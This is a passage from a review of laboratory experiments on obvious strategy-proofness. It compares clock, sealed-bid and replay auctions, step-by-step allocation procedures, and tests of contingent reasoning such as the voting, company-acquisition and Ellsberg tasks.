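How much this head start matters depends on how often people take part. A family that ranks schools once can't learn from its mistakes the way regular bidders at an auction house can. For one-time participants, the first-round results are the relevant ones, and they favour the live formats. Even in the live formats, first-round errors of €6 to €10 were larger than the winner's expected earnings of about €4. Many subjects did not find the dominant strategy straight away, though it may have been obvious in Li's sense.

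Obvious dominance can also explain why replays work. A bidder who has watched the price climb may imagine the clock before she makes her next sealed bid, asking herself whether she would stay at 48, at 49 and at 50. This would turn one hard choice into a series of easy ones. If so, Li was right about what makes the clock auction easy, but people can benefit from it without bidding live.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch come close to this view, writing that the theory captures how a clock simplifies bidding but goes too far in requiring live decisions. A statistical model they fitted to the bids supports this, since bids in the replay formats looked more like the result of step-by-step decisions than of a single choice among all possible bids.

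This defence preserves the intuition behind the theory but makes the theory less useful to designers. Li's classification depends only on the rules of the game and what participants know when they act. A replay changes neither, yet it accounts for about half of the gap. So a designer can't tell from the classification alone how well people will bid after a few rounds.

Replays could help where a live auction is impractical, for example in an online market with bidders in many time zones. But they help only from the second bid onwards. For people who take part once, the organiser would have to provide practice rounds first, perhaps against computer bidders.

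Automatic bidding on eBay resembles a sealed bid with a replay, because a bidder sets a limit and the site then raises her bid as needed up to that limit. Garratt, Walker and Wooders studied experienced eBay users. Watching prices rise may have discouraged these users from overbidding without teaching them to bid their values. The resemblance is loose, though, because eBay users can raise their limits during an auction and often don't know exactly what an item is worth to them.

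### From the clock to the sealed bid

Harstad (2001), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, found that experience in a clock auction only partly helps people use the dominant strategy in a later sealed-bid auction. Sealed bidders kept overbidding even after gaining experience. Those who had first taken part in an English auction bid closer to their values, but they seemed to have learned a fairly limited lesson.

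Harstad also tested *price lists*. Each bidder marked which prices on an ordered list were acceptable, and her highest acceptable price became her bid in a second-price auction. Bidders answered the same yes-or-no questions as in a clock auction, but they answered all of them before the auction started.

Yes-or-no questions may be easier than choosing a number, but that is not enough to explain why people bid better on a clock than in a sealed-bid auction. Bidders with a list also answer yes-or-no questions, yet according to Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Harstad's list bidders tended to bid below their values, and their bids varied a great deal. Practice with lists also helped less in later sealed-bid auctions than practice with a clock.

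Harstad concluded that people had partly learned to consider prices one by one, but had mostly gained "a crude awareness that overbidding leads to losses". He thought it too optimistic to say that they had learned from the clock to recognise the dominant strategy.

Someone who has learned only that high bids are dangerous will lower their bids without knowing how far. That could explain why people underbid more often than they overbid after watching blind replays. A smaller average error therefore does not prove that bidders understand the auction. If a bidder with a value of 50 lowers her bid from 60 to 45, her error falls by half, but she may be no closer to seeing why she should bid 50.

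### Why rivals' exits might matter

The benefit of seeing exits is harder to explain, because other bidders' exits give a bidder no information about what the prize is worth to her. In the standard auctions, errors were €1.80 smaller on average when the live clock showed exits than when it hid them. In the replay formats, showing exits reduced errors by €1.19, which could be due to chance. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch find the effect puzzling and know of no theory that would have predicted it.

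The researchers tested whether what subjects saw in one auction affected their errors in the next. On the full live clock, a bidder's error was €1.55 smaller if at least one rival had left within €2 of her own value in the previous auction. They found no significant effect in the other formats, and suggest that seeing a rival leave near her own value helps a bidder understand when to leave, but only if she sees it during a live auction.

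This is weak evidence, because the researchers thought of the test after seeing the main results. It also doesn't establish that live exits are special, because the estimated effect was even larger with the blind replay, at €2.02, though too imprecise to be significant.

People may have copied one another. The four values in a group shared a common component and could differ by at most €20, so someone who left soon after her rivals would often leave at a price fairly close to her own value, even if she didn't understand the auction.

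An experiment with independent values makes it less likely that copying is the full explanation. *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions* (Kagel and Levin 2006; journal version 2009) compared three auctions for several identical units. Four bidders each wanted two units, and either two or three were for sale. The computer drew the values independently between $0 and $7.50, and a bidder's second unit was never worth more to her than her first.

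One of the three auctions was Vickrey's sealed-bid auction for several units. The highest bids win, and winners pay the highest losing bids that other people made. Suppose two units are for sale, and the four bidders value their first and second units as follows:

| Bidder | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1 |
| Dan | 3 | 1 |

If everyone bids truthfully, Ana and Ben win one unit each. Ben pays 5, the highest losing bid. Ana made that bid herself, so she pays 4. People find this rule hard to follow. Kagel and Levin quote the economists Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow, who told the Federal Communications Commission in 1993 that even doctoral students had trouble understanding a description of it.

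The other two auctions used Ausubel's clock, which produces the same result in steps. As the price rises, bidders reduce the number of units they want. A bidder *clinches* a unit, meaning she wins it at the current price, once her rivals together want too few units to use up the supply. When the price reaches 4, Cleo leaves and Ana's rivals want only one of the two units, so Ana clinches the other at 4. At 5 she stops bidding for a second unit, and Ben clinches the remaining one at that price.

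In the full version of this clock, the screen showed every reduction in demand as it happened, along with the units a bidder had clinched and her profit on them. In the blind version, bidders learned nothing about the outcome until the price had reached $7.50.

Bidding one's values is a dominant strategy in the sealed-bid auction and on the blind clock, but not on the full clock, because rivals can react to what they see. Suppose two units are for sale, and a bidder values a first unit at 7 and a second at 5. She faces two rivals who want one unit each. One stays in well past 6. The other will normally leave at 6, but will leave at 3 if he sees her give up a unit at 2. If she bids her values, she gets one unit at a price of 6 and earns 1. If she gives up a unit at 2, she gets one unit at 3 and earns 4.

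People bid closest to their values on the full clock, even though a designer who cared only about dominance would avoid it. The full clock was also significantly more efficient, meaning that the units went to people who valued them more. Kagel and Levin report that other experimenters had found similar bidding on a clock with visible exits, though Manelli, Sefton and Wilner found no gain in efficiency.

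Kagel and Levin attribute the benefit to bidders seeing that they could lose money. Suppose a bidder is still in at a price above her value and can see that she will win if one more rival leaves. She knows that she would lose money by winning, and that this could happen at the next price. On a blind clock, she can tell herself that plenty of rivals are still in and that it is safe to stay a little longer.

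This explains why visible exits might reduce overbidding, but they may also keep people from leaving too early. In the statistical model that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch fitted to their single-object auctions, bidders on the full clock were better at avoiding bids below their values, but not bids above them. Perhaps a bidder is more willing to stay when she can see rivals leaving and a profitable win getting closer.

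The two experiments also hid different information. Besides exits, Kagel and Levin's blind clock hid whether a bidder had already won and how much she had earned. Their subjects may have done worse because they learned of their losses late. The blind clock in Berlin stopped as soon as one bidder remained, so the winner found out at once. However, it displayed the original number of bidders throughout, which could have misled anyone who forgot that the number never changed. Kagel and Levin also ran a blind clock for a single object, but with only 13 subjects.

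### How far learning can explain the gap

In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, a short summary of their experiment, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people "do not look for dominance" and therefore don't see it, whether or not it is obvious in theory. People have to discover it from feedback, and whether they do depends largely on how the organiser presents that feedback.

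The three sealed-bid formats provide the best evidence for this. Subjects faced the same strategic problem and started with the same errors, but those who watched replays improved differently from those who did not. Neither obvious dominance nor a taste for winning would predict that difference without a further assumption about learning.

Schneider and Porter studied experience and cognitive ability in *Effects of experience, choice architecture, and cognitive reflection in strategy-proof mechanisms* (2020). As Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch describe it, experience made dominant play more common in both strategy-proof and obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, and could substitute for ability at the individual level. Some people may work out the right strategy from the rules, while others need to play for a while. If so, the claim that people in general don't look for dominance is too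 strong.

Schneider and Porter also found that switching from sealed bids to a clock had a larger effect than experience. Learning could still explain this result, because a clock also changes what people learn from each round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of format from that of experience. The replay formats are more informative because they change only what people see after bidding.

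Learning can also spread within a group. If some bidders on a full clock learn to leave at their values, their exits become a better guide for the others, who may then improve too. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch offer this as a possible explanation for the large effect of visible exits. If so, the almost 40 percent that they attribute to visible exits includes the benefit of watching rivals who bid better, and it could be smaller in a group where everyone bids badly.

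The learning explanation is much less precise than obvious dominance because it doesn't predict which kind of feedback will help. Writing every bid on a blackboard did not stop overbidding in the 1987 experiment, whereas a replay largely prevented it in Berlin, and nobody had a theory of how the effects of these two displays should differ. Until someone does, almost any difference that emerges over several rounds will seem to fit the learning explanation.

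It also can't explain differences that appear from the start, such as live bidders' smaller errors in the first Berlin auction or the advantage of picking in turn in Li's one-round serial dictatorship.

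## Experiments on dividing and exchanging goods

Most of the evidence for obvious dominance comes from auctions and from people picking objects in turn. One experiment tested it instead with pairs of subjects dividing a fixed quantity, and another with groups of five trading objects they already owned. Each included an obviously strategy-proof procedure, similar to a clock auction, in which a participant moves along a line and decides at each point whether to stop or go on. Only one of the two procedures produced better results than simultaneous reports.

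### Dividing 20 units between two people

Brown and colleagues used the uniform rule. In their example, an instructor has 20 hours of tutoring and 20 hours of grading to divide between two assistants, each of whom must work 20 hours. An assistant's tutoring hours therefore determine their grading hours.

Suppose one assistant would like 17 hours of tutoring and the other 5. Together they want 22 hours, but only 20 are available. The one who wants 5 gets all 5 because that is less than an equal share, and the other gets the remaining 15. If they preferred 13 and 3 hours, 4 hours would be left over, and the one who wants 3 would have to take them and work 7.

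Neither assistant can gain by lying. The one who prefers 17 hours can't get more than 15 by exaggerating, because the other's report of 5 leaves only 15, and she gets less if she reports less than 15. According to *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026), the uniform rule is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule for this problem whose allocations don't depend on people's names.

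But truthful reporting is not obviously dominant. Someone who prefers 5 units and reports 5 may end up with 10, which earns her 15 points. If she reports 4 and her partner reports 15, she gets 5 units and earns 20 points. Reporting 5 would also have earned her 20 points in that case, but Li's test doesn't hold the partner's report fixed when it compares her options.

Brown and colleagues compared four formats:

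- In the direct format, both people report a preferred amount at the same time.
- In the sequential format, one person reports first and the other sees this report before responding.
- In the obviously strategy-proof format, which Arribillaga, Massó and Neme devised, both people start with 10 units and request 9, 10 or 11. If one requests 9 and the other 11, the division changes to match. It then keeps moving by one unit in the same direction until somebody stops it or one person has nothing left. Any other pair of requests leaves both with 10 for good.
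- In the live-feedback format, both people report at the same time but can change their reports until time runs out. Meanwhile, each sees the other's current report and what she would get from each of her own possible reports.

In the third format, a person should move towards her preferred amount and stop when she gets there. This strategy is obviously dominant, because going on towards that amount can't leave her further from it than stopping early could. She also needs to plan only one move ahead.

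The live-feedback format is equivalent to the direct one in that only the final reports count. However, it adds some strategies, because a subject could display a false report to influence her partner and change it at the last moment.

### How often pairs reached the intended division

The experiment had 160 subjects at Texas A&M University, each of whom used only one format: 52 used the direct format, 38 the sequential, 46 the obviously strategy-proof and 24 the live-feedback format. They played 12 periods, each with a new random partner, and earned $26.19 on average. Both members of a pair knew both preferred amounts. The figures below come from the April 2024 working paper; *Economic Theory* published the study in 2026.

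| Preferred amounts | Intended division | Direct | Sequential | Obviously strategy-proof | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 10 and 10 | 79% | 68% | 70% | 88% |
| 15 and 16 | 10 and 10 | 87% | 63% | 74% | 96% |
| 4 and 16 | 4 and 16 | 27% | 42% | 20% | 58% |
| 3 and 13 | 7 and 13 | 42% | 39% | 24% | 63% |
| 5 and 17 | 5 and 15 | 21% | 47% | 26% | 58% |
| 9 and 11 | 9 and 11 | 37% | 63% | 50% | 79% |
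| All pairs | | 48.7% | 53.9% | 43.8% | 73.6% |

Live feedback produced the intended division about 25 percentage points more often than the direct format, and it had the highest rate of any format for every pair of preferred amounts. The sequential format had a small advantage that was only marginally significant. The obviously strategy-proof format did slightly worse than the direct one, but this difference could be due to chance.

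The researchers ran the obviously strategy-proof sessions in June 2021 and all the others in October 2017, so the subjects may have differed in ways unrelated to the format. The live-feedback results come from only two sessions, although an advantage this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to which subjects happened to attend.

### Right divisions from untruthful reports

Only 35 percent of reports in the direct format were truthful, and both members of a pair were truthful 14 percent of the time. Pairs still reached the intended division 49 percent of the time, because many untruthful reports also lead to it.

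When the preferred amounts are 3 and 4, for example, two people reporting at random would reach the intended division 55 percent of the time, because any two reports on the same side of 10 produce that division. The high success rates in the first two rows of the table are therefore weak evidence that people understood the rule.

The other four rows are more informative, because random reports would produce the intended division less than 5 percent of the time. The average success rates over these rows were 32 percent in the direct format, 48 percent in the sequential format, 30 percent in the obviously strategy-proof format and 65 percent with live feedback.

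Even here, the two subjects don't both have to be truthful. If the subject who prefers 5 says so, the subject who prefers 17 can report anything from 15 to 20 and still get 15. Since she knows her partner's preferred amount, she can guess her partner's report and choose a good response. In the direct format, 71 percent of reports were a best response to the partner's actual report, about twice the share that were truthful.

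In most auction and school-choice experiments, subjects don't know what the others want, so they have a harder time guessing a good report. The direct format might have done worse in Texas if the preferred amounts had been private.

### Why the step-by-step version gained nothing

In the obviously strategy-proof format, 68 percent of individual moves were correct, about twice the rate of truthful reports in the direct format. Part of this difference arises because a subject has only three possible first requests but 21 possible reports. Only 46 percent of subjects made no mistake at any point they reached. Even this figure may overstate how well subjects chose, because a partner who stopped early could prevent a subject from reaching the point where she would have made a mistake.

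Small errors add up over several moves. With 95 percent accuracy at each move, a subject gets through five moves without a mistake only 77 percent of the time. A pair whose preferred amounts are 5 and 17 has to make 11 correct decisions. Both must choose the right direction, both must let the division move on four times, and the one who prefers 5 must then stop it. At the same accuracy, such pairs would succeed 57 percent of the time, but they actually succeeded 26 percent of the time.

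The shortfall arises because the mistakes were not spread evenly:

| Decision | Share correct |
|---|---|
| First request | 57% |
| Going on towards the preferred amount | 95% |
| Stopping at the preferred amount | 61% |
| Stopping after the division has moved the wrong way | 28% |

Subjects handled the long middle of the procedure easily but struggled to start in the right direction and to stop. The last row could partly reflect confused subjects being more likely to reach that position. But when Brown and colleagues compared moves by the same subject, they still found that subjects were about 42 percentage points less likely to choose correctly when they had to stop than when they had to go on.

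The default on the screen may have contributed to the gap. The division continued unless somebody pressed a button within a fixed time, so a subject who did nothing was counted as choosing to continue, even when she should have stopped. If inattention was common, the 95 percent overstates how well subjects understood the procedure and the 61 percent understates it.

Mistakes also matter more in the step-by-step format. When one person wants more than 10 and the other wants less, a wrong first request by either leaves both with 10. In the direct format, a subject who prefers 17 can report 20 without affecting the division. An organiser who splits one report into many small decisions therefore needs people to be much more accurate at each decision than they were on the original report.

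Pycia and Troyan's theory did slightly better than obvious dominance here. Subjects were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose correctly when they didn't need to plan any later moves, but this effect was only marginally significant and was small compared with the difficulty they had in stopping.

### Feedback before reports become final

The sequential and live-feedback formats both let a subject see what her partner is reporting, so she has to consider only one case at a time instead of everything her partner might do.

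In the sequential format, only the second person has this advantage. Second movers chose a best response 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for subjects in the direct format. First movers were truthful about as often as subjects in the direct format, but their reports were on average 3.7 units from their preferred amounts, compared with 2.8 in the direct format. Some untruthful reports by a first mover are harmless if the second mover responds well, but first movers chose these no more often than subjects in the direct format. The gain came from second movers, who made up for the first movers' errors.

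With live feedback, each person could see the other's current report and respond to it, and 88 percent of final reports were best responses. This depended on people not showing one report and then switching to another, and current reports did predict the final ones increasingly well as time ran out.

Live feedback also raised the share of final reports that were truthful to half, compared with 35 percent in the direct format and 37 percent among second movers. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because the partner's report kept changing. A second mover who prefers 17 and sees a fixed report of 5 has no reason to choose 17 over 16 or 18. If she watches her partner's report change, 16 may stop being a best response, but 17 will remain one. In 73 percent of periods with live feedback, the truthful report was the only one that would have been best against every report the subject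 had seen her partner try, compared with 13 percent of periods for second movers.

More truthful reports also made it easier for partners to do well. Under the uniform rule, a pair reaches the intended division if one person reports truthfully and the other merely chooses a best response.

Subjects received this feedback while they could still correct a mistake, whereas the auction replays in Berlin came after people had committed to their bids. The feedback's success supports the idea that people have trouble comparing options across many cases, but it is evidence against using obvious dominance as a guide to design. By that standard, live feedback is no simpler than the direct format, yet subjects did far better with it than with the only obviously strategy-proof format in the experiment.

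### Trading objects on a line

In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) ran an experiment at the University of Osaka in which the obviously strategy-proof format did best. Five people each own one of five objects that have a natural order, such as appointments at different times of day. Each person has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes objects less the further away they are.

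The researchers compared two rules for reallocating the objects, top trading cycles and the *Crawler*, which Sophie Bade introduced in 2019. Under the Crawler, anyone who prefers her own object to all the others remaining keeps it and leaves. Neighbours on the line who each prefer the other's object then swap, and these two steps repeat until everyone has left.

In an example with three people, Ana has the 9 o'clock appointment and wants 11, Ben has 10 and wants 9, and Cleo has 11 and wants 10. Ana prefers 10 to 9, so she and Ben swap first. Ben now has his favourite and leaves. Ana then swaps her 10 for Cleo's 11, and everyone has what they wanted. Top trading cycles would produce the same result through a single three-way trade.

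Each rule had a list version and a step-by-step version. In the step-by-step Crawler, people first choose whether to keep their object or try for a neighbouring one. Someone who tries for a neighbouring object can't change direction later, and at each later choice she either keeps what she holds or tries for the next available object. Continuing towards her favourite is safe because at worst she keeps what she already has, which makes truthful play obviously dominant.

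In the step-by-step version of top trading cycles, people first choose any of the five objects. The computer carries out the trades these choices allow, and anyone whose chosen object is gone then picks the nearest available object on one side or the other. Truthful play is a dominant strategy but not an obviously dominant one.

The experiment had 200 subjects, 50 in each of the four formats, who played 20 rounds in randomly changing groups. A subject's favourite object was worth 2,250 yen and her least favourite 250, and the researchers paid her for one randomly chosen round. She knew only her own preferences and starting object, and after each round she learned only which object she had received. All four formats used the same 20 problems, chosen so that truthful play would produce the same allocation under both rules and nobody would end up with the object she started with. Differences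 in results therefore had to come from how people played.

To measure welfare, the researchers scored each object by its rank in its new owner's preferences and compared the group's total score with the total that truthful play would have produced.

| Format | Share of truthful-play welfare | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler, list | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Crawler, step by step | 93% | 94% | 63% |
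| Top trading cycles, list | 86% | 69% | 66% |
| Top trading cycles, step by step | 80% | 52% | 52% |

The step-by-step version improved welfare under the Crawler but reduced it under top trading cycles. It also raised the share of subjects who were truthful throughout by 13 percentage points under the Crawler and lowered it by 14 points under top trading cycles.

The measures of truthfulness are not fully comparable. Subjects first chose among at most three options in the step-by-step Crawler, but among five in the step-by-step version of top trading cycles, so a random first choice was more likely to be truthful in the Crawler. However, being truthful throughout the step-by-step Crawler could require several correct decisions, whereas subjects in the list formats only had to choose the right one of 16 permitted lists.

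The welfare comparison avoids this problem, but it rests on just two sessions per format. When the researchers treated each group in each round as independent, the step-by-step Crawler did significantly better than all three other formats. When they allowed for similarities within sessions, its lead over top trading cycles with lists was no longer significant, and its lead over the Crawler with lists was only marginally significant.

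The timing is also hard to explain by obvious dominance. Participants did about equally well in all four formats for the first three rounds, and did better in the step-by-step Crawler only from the fourth. If they could recognise its dominant strategy immediately, they should have done better in it from the start. They seem to have needed some practice, even though the procedure was simple and they learned nothing about the others' choices.

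Chernulich and colleagues test other explanations by comparing the two step-by-step formats. Bó and Hakimov had attributed part of the benefit of applying to universities one at a time to the feedback people get when an application fails. In Osaka, subjects in both step-by-step formats found out when their chosen object went to someone else, but one of these formats did best and the other worst, so this kind of feedback is not enough to make a step-by-step format succeed. Nagel and Saitto's measure of complexity doesn't predict the results either. It assigns 15 to both list formats and 5 to both step-by-step ones, so the format with the worst results counts as simpler than either list.

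The step-by-step Crawler, the best of the four formats, was the only one with an obviously dominant strategy. It was also the only one that let people compare the object they held with its neighbours and move gradually. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

### How far the gap extends

In both the Texas and Osaka procedures, people choose a direction and then decide when to stop. Yet 94 percent of first moves were correct in Osaka and only 57 percent in Texas. Some of the mistakes in Texas were harmless, since a subject who prefers 3 loses nothing by requesting 10 if her partner also wants less than 10. But among subjects who preferred 9, 11 or 13, whose partners always wanted to move in the opposite direction, still only 61 percent of first moves were correct.

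Later mistakes may also have had different consequences. In Osaka, about a third of the subjects who started in the right direction later made a mistake, but groups still achieved 93 percent of the welfare that truthful play would have produced. Someone who stops one object too early may still have her second choice. In Texas, stopping too early left people closer to their preferred amounts than they had been at the start, but a wrong first request could eliminate all the pair's gains from moving.

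These results show that the advantage of sequential formats depends on the particular procedure, and that obvious strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee it. In the studies that Zhang reviewed, the benefit of obvious strategy-proofness also ranged from substantial to marginal.

The size of the gap also depends on how well people do in the direct version. In Osaka, subjects in the two list formats chose from the same 16 lists, and truthful lists would have led to the same allocations. But subjects were truthful 66 percent of the time under top trading cycles and 49 percent under the Crawler, perhaps because the Crawler was described as a series of swaps between neighbours, which led some people to put a nearby object first. Welfare under the step-by-step Crawler was 12 percentage points higher than under its own list version, but only 7 points higher than under the list version of top trading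 cycles. Under top trading cycles, people did better with lists than with the step-by-step version.

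## Do people fail at contingent reasoning? Tests outside allocation mechanisms

Obvious dominance explains the gap between formats by assuming that people have trouble comparing two choices separately for each thing the others might do. Economists have tested this assumption with votes, company purchases and bets on coloured balls. These tasks are small enough to show where the comparison goes wrong, which could happen in three ways:

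- People may fail to imagine an event that has not happened. A sealed bidder choosing between 50 and 60, for example, has to picture a highest rival bid between the two.
- They may lose track when several events matter at once. In Zhang's auction with whole-dollar bids, a bidder comparing $4 with $7 has to work through highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6.
- They may draw the wrong conclusion from what others do. In a *common-value* auction, such as one for drilling rights, the prize is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows exactly how much. Winning is then bad news, because it suggests that the other bidders had less favourable information.

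A bidder in a private-value auction doesn't need to make this last kind of inference, because she can't learn what the prize is worth to her from rivals' bids. If failures of contingent reasoning cause the gap in these auctions, bidders must have trouble imagining events or handling several of them.

A wrong choice doesn't establish either difficulty, because people choose wrongly for many reasons. In their review of these experiments, *Cognitive Limitations*, Niederle and Vespa (2023) therefore say that someone fails at contingent thinking only if she chooses badly without help but well when the presentation directs her to the events that matter.

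### Voting before and after seeing the other votes

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, asked subjects to vote on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten red and blue balls. Subjects knew how many balls there were of each colour. Two computers also voted, based on the drawn ball's colour, and the subject earned $2 if the majority chose the right colour. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each computer voted blue with a probability that the subject knew, and otherwise red.

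The subject should vote blue even if nine of the ten balls are red. If the drawn ball is red, the computers already form a red majority, so her vote can change the result only if the ball is blue. Most subjects instead voted for the more common colour in the jar or the colour the computers were more likely to choose.

Some subjects voted without seeing the computers' votes, while others saw them before voting. The figures below come from the working version, Esponda and Vespa (2012), *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*.

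| Version | Subjects voting optimally |
|---|---|
| Computers' votes hidden, no feedback | 22% |
| Computers' votes hidden, feedback after each round | 50% |
| Computers' votes visible | 78% |
| Computers' votes hidden, after 93 rounds with visible votes | 21% |

The last two rows describe the same people. When they saw the computers disagree, most of them worked out that the ball had to be blue, so the inference was not too hard. They failed to make the same inference about a disagreement they had not seen.

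Knowing the relevant facts wasn't enough either. Late in the experiment, the researchers asked subjects with hidden votes whether their vote could change the majority if the ball was red. Of the 76 who were still voting wrongly, 62 correctly said it couldn't, but only 5 of those 62 then started voting optimally.

Another version comes closer to a private-value auction, because the computers knew nothing about the ball. The subject earned $2 if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour, and the computers' rules guaranteed at least one red vote. She would therefore earn the $2 on a red ball however she voted, so she should vote blue. About 64 percent of subjects failed to do so consistently. People evidently struggle even when the other voters have no information about the ball, though subjects still had to work out from the rules that at least one computer would vote red. Esponda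 and Vespa did not run this version with visible votes, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from having to imagine them.

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) also separates reasoning about information that has not yet arrived from comparing several possible pieces of information, in an experiment on how people revise their beliefs. Another version of the paper reports that people treat hypothetical information as less informative.

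### Buying a company of unknown value

In the company task, a firm is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer makes one offer without knowing the firm's value. The owner knows it and accepts any offer that is at least what the firm is worth to the owner. The buyer's profits are as follows.

| Offer | If the firm is worth 20 | If the firm is worth 120 | Average |
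|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Refused, 0 | 5 |
| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −15 |

Any other offer is worse than one of these two, because the buyer either gets nothing or pays more than necessary for the same firm. She should offer 20 unless she enjoys risk very much. Many people offer 120, apparently because they think about the gain of 60 on a good firm and overlook the loss of 90 on a bad one.

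Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, replaced the owner with a computer, so buyers had no human opponent to outguess. They used values of 20 and 119. In the first round of one version, 49 percent of subjects offered the low value, 23 percent the high value, and 28 percent some other amount. Experience and feedback did not eliminate the high offers.

As Esponda and Vespa point out, the high offers can't be explained just by a failure to draw the right conclusion from the owner's acceptance, which is what the task seems to test. A low offer can only buy a bad firm. A buyer who missed that connection would expect to get an average firm, worth 105 to her, for 20, so she would be even keener to offer 20.

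Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tested whether uncertainty caused these failures. In their main comparison, some subjects faced the usual task, while others faced two firms, one worth 20 and the other worth 120, and made a single offer to both owners. An offer of 20 bought only the cheap firm and earned 10 for certain. An offer of 120 bought both, losing 90 on the cheap firm and gaining 60 on the other, for a certain loss of 30. A third group faced one firm whose value they knew.

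Subjects made 20 offers with values far apart, as in the example, and then 5 with values close together, all without feedback. The higher offer was better when the values were close together. The table shows the share of subjects who made the best offer in all of the last ten rounds, counting the low offer as best when the values were far apart.

| Version | Values to consider | Uncertainty | Consistently best offers |
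|---|---|---|---|
| One firm of known value | 1 | No | 62.6% |
| Two firms of known value | 2 | No | 41.5% |
| One firm with two possible values | 2 | Yes | 19.7% |

Having to consider two values lowered the share by about 21 percentage points, and making them uncertain lowered it by another 22. In a second sample, uncertainty accounted for about 40 percent of the total drop.

A taste for risk doesn't explain the effect of uncertainty. When the values were 48 and 54, for example, an offer of 54 earned either 18 or 27, while an offer of 48 earned either 24 or nothing. Anyone who prefers more money should offer 54, regardless of their attitude to risk. In the five rounds of this kind, 65 percent of subjects with two certain firms always made the higher offer, compared with 48 percent of those with one uncertain firm.

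The researchers also paid subjects to write useful advice for a later participant. Among subjects who faced two firms of known value, 53 percent mentioned all four combinations of offer and value, compared with 27 percent of those who faced one firm of uncertain value. This difference statistically accounted for more than half of the gap in performance. The result suggests that certainty makes people more likely to consider every case, although people who understand the task better may simply write fuller advice.

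Obvious dominance explains only part of the difficulty. With two certain firms, each offer has one possible total payoff, so an offer of 20 is obviously dominant. Most subjects still didn't choose well consistently, and more than a third failed even with a single firm of known value. A single mistake in ten rounds counted as failure, but some subjects must have had trouble with the arithmetic or the rules as well as with contingencies.

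### Asking about the one event that matters

The *sure-thing principle* of decision theory allows a sharper test. Suppose two options pay the same unless some event happens. Under this principle, if you would prefer the first option knowing that the event had happened, you should also prefer it before you know whether it has. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested whether people make the same choice when the experimenter singles out the event that matters.

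One of their five tasks was a second-price auction with a private value, though the instructions avoided auction language. The prize was worth $5.50, and a subject who did not win received $3 instead, so winning was worthwhile only at a price below $2.50. A computer bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50 with equal probability, and the subject chose a whole-dollar bid from $1 to $8. Her earnings were as follows.

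| Subject's bid | Computer bids $0.50 | Computer bids $4.50 | Computer bids $8.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $4 | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| $5 to $8 | $5 | $1 | $3 |

In the ordinary presentation, 32 percent of subjects bid too high. In the *contingent* presentation, the instructions first stated what the subject would earn in the cases where her bid made no difference, then asked her to choose for the case where it did. Only 13 percent bid too high. Subjects still made one decision, before learning anything about the computer's bid, so the improvement can't come from bidding live or from watching a price rise.

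When 131 other subjects saw both presentations, about four in five of those who had bid too high in the first corrected themselves in the second, while only 2 percent of those who had bid well got worse. Practice may have helped, since these subjects all saw the ordinary presentation first. With the order reversed, about as many people gave inconsistent answers, though some of the differences between presentations were smaller.

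In the contingent presentation, subjects have the payoffs worked out for them and are asked to choose as though the relevant event had happened. To separate these two kinds of help, Esponda and Vespa ran another treatment that explained the payoffs without asking subjects to imagine the event. It used a simpler version of the voting task, in which the jar held seven white balls and three black ones. Both computers voted white if the ball was white and split their votes if it was black, so voting black guaranteed the $5 prize.

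In the ordinary presentation, 85 percent of subjects voted for white. Explaining when their vote mattered reduced this only to 78 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking them to choose for the case in which their vote mattered reduced the share to 46 percent.

The pattern was similar in a bet that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, which involves no other voters or bidders. A jar holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One option pays $10 if the ball drawn is red or blue, and the other pays $10 if it is yellow or blue. A blue ball pays either way, so the choice is between red and yellow. In the ordinary presentation, 25 percent of subjects chose the option that includes red, compared with 52 percent when the experimenters asked them to choose for the case in which the ball was not blue. Neither choice is a mistake, but the choice shouldn't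 depend on how the bet is presented.

These results support the idea that people fail to imagine relevant events, but the vote is hard to reconcile with obvious dominance. Niederle and Vespa point out that voting black is obviously dominant, since it earns at least $5 and voting white earns at most $5, yet most people don't choose it. (Esponda and Vespa write that the task has no obviously dominant option, but Li's definition allows a tie.) Niederle and Vespa suspect that obvious dominance predicts behaviour well when the format places people in the event that matters. A clock auction does this by having people decide at each price, but the vote does not.

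### The same game as a table and as a tree

In 1994, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson had people play simple games either by choosing simultaneously from a table of payoffs or by moving in turn along a game tree. Behaviour differed strongly between the two versions.

A small example shows how the format of a game can matter. The first player can end the game, which gives the second player 4, or continue, which lets the second player choose between 3 and 1. When the game is shown as a table, the second player chooses between an option that pays 4 or 3, depending on the first player's move, and one that pays 4 or 1. The better option is dominant but not obviously dominant, because its worst result, 3, is lower than the other option's best, 4. When the game is shown as a tree, she acts only if the first player has continued, so she simply chooses 3 over 1.

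Second players chose their dominant strategy much more often when Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson presented a simultaneous game of this type as though the players moved in turn. Neither player saw the other's move, so the dominant strategy was no more obvious in Li's sense. The presentation probably worked like Esponda and Vespa's contingent questions, by drawing attention to the event in which the choice mattered.

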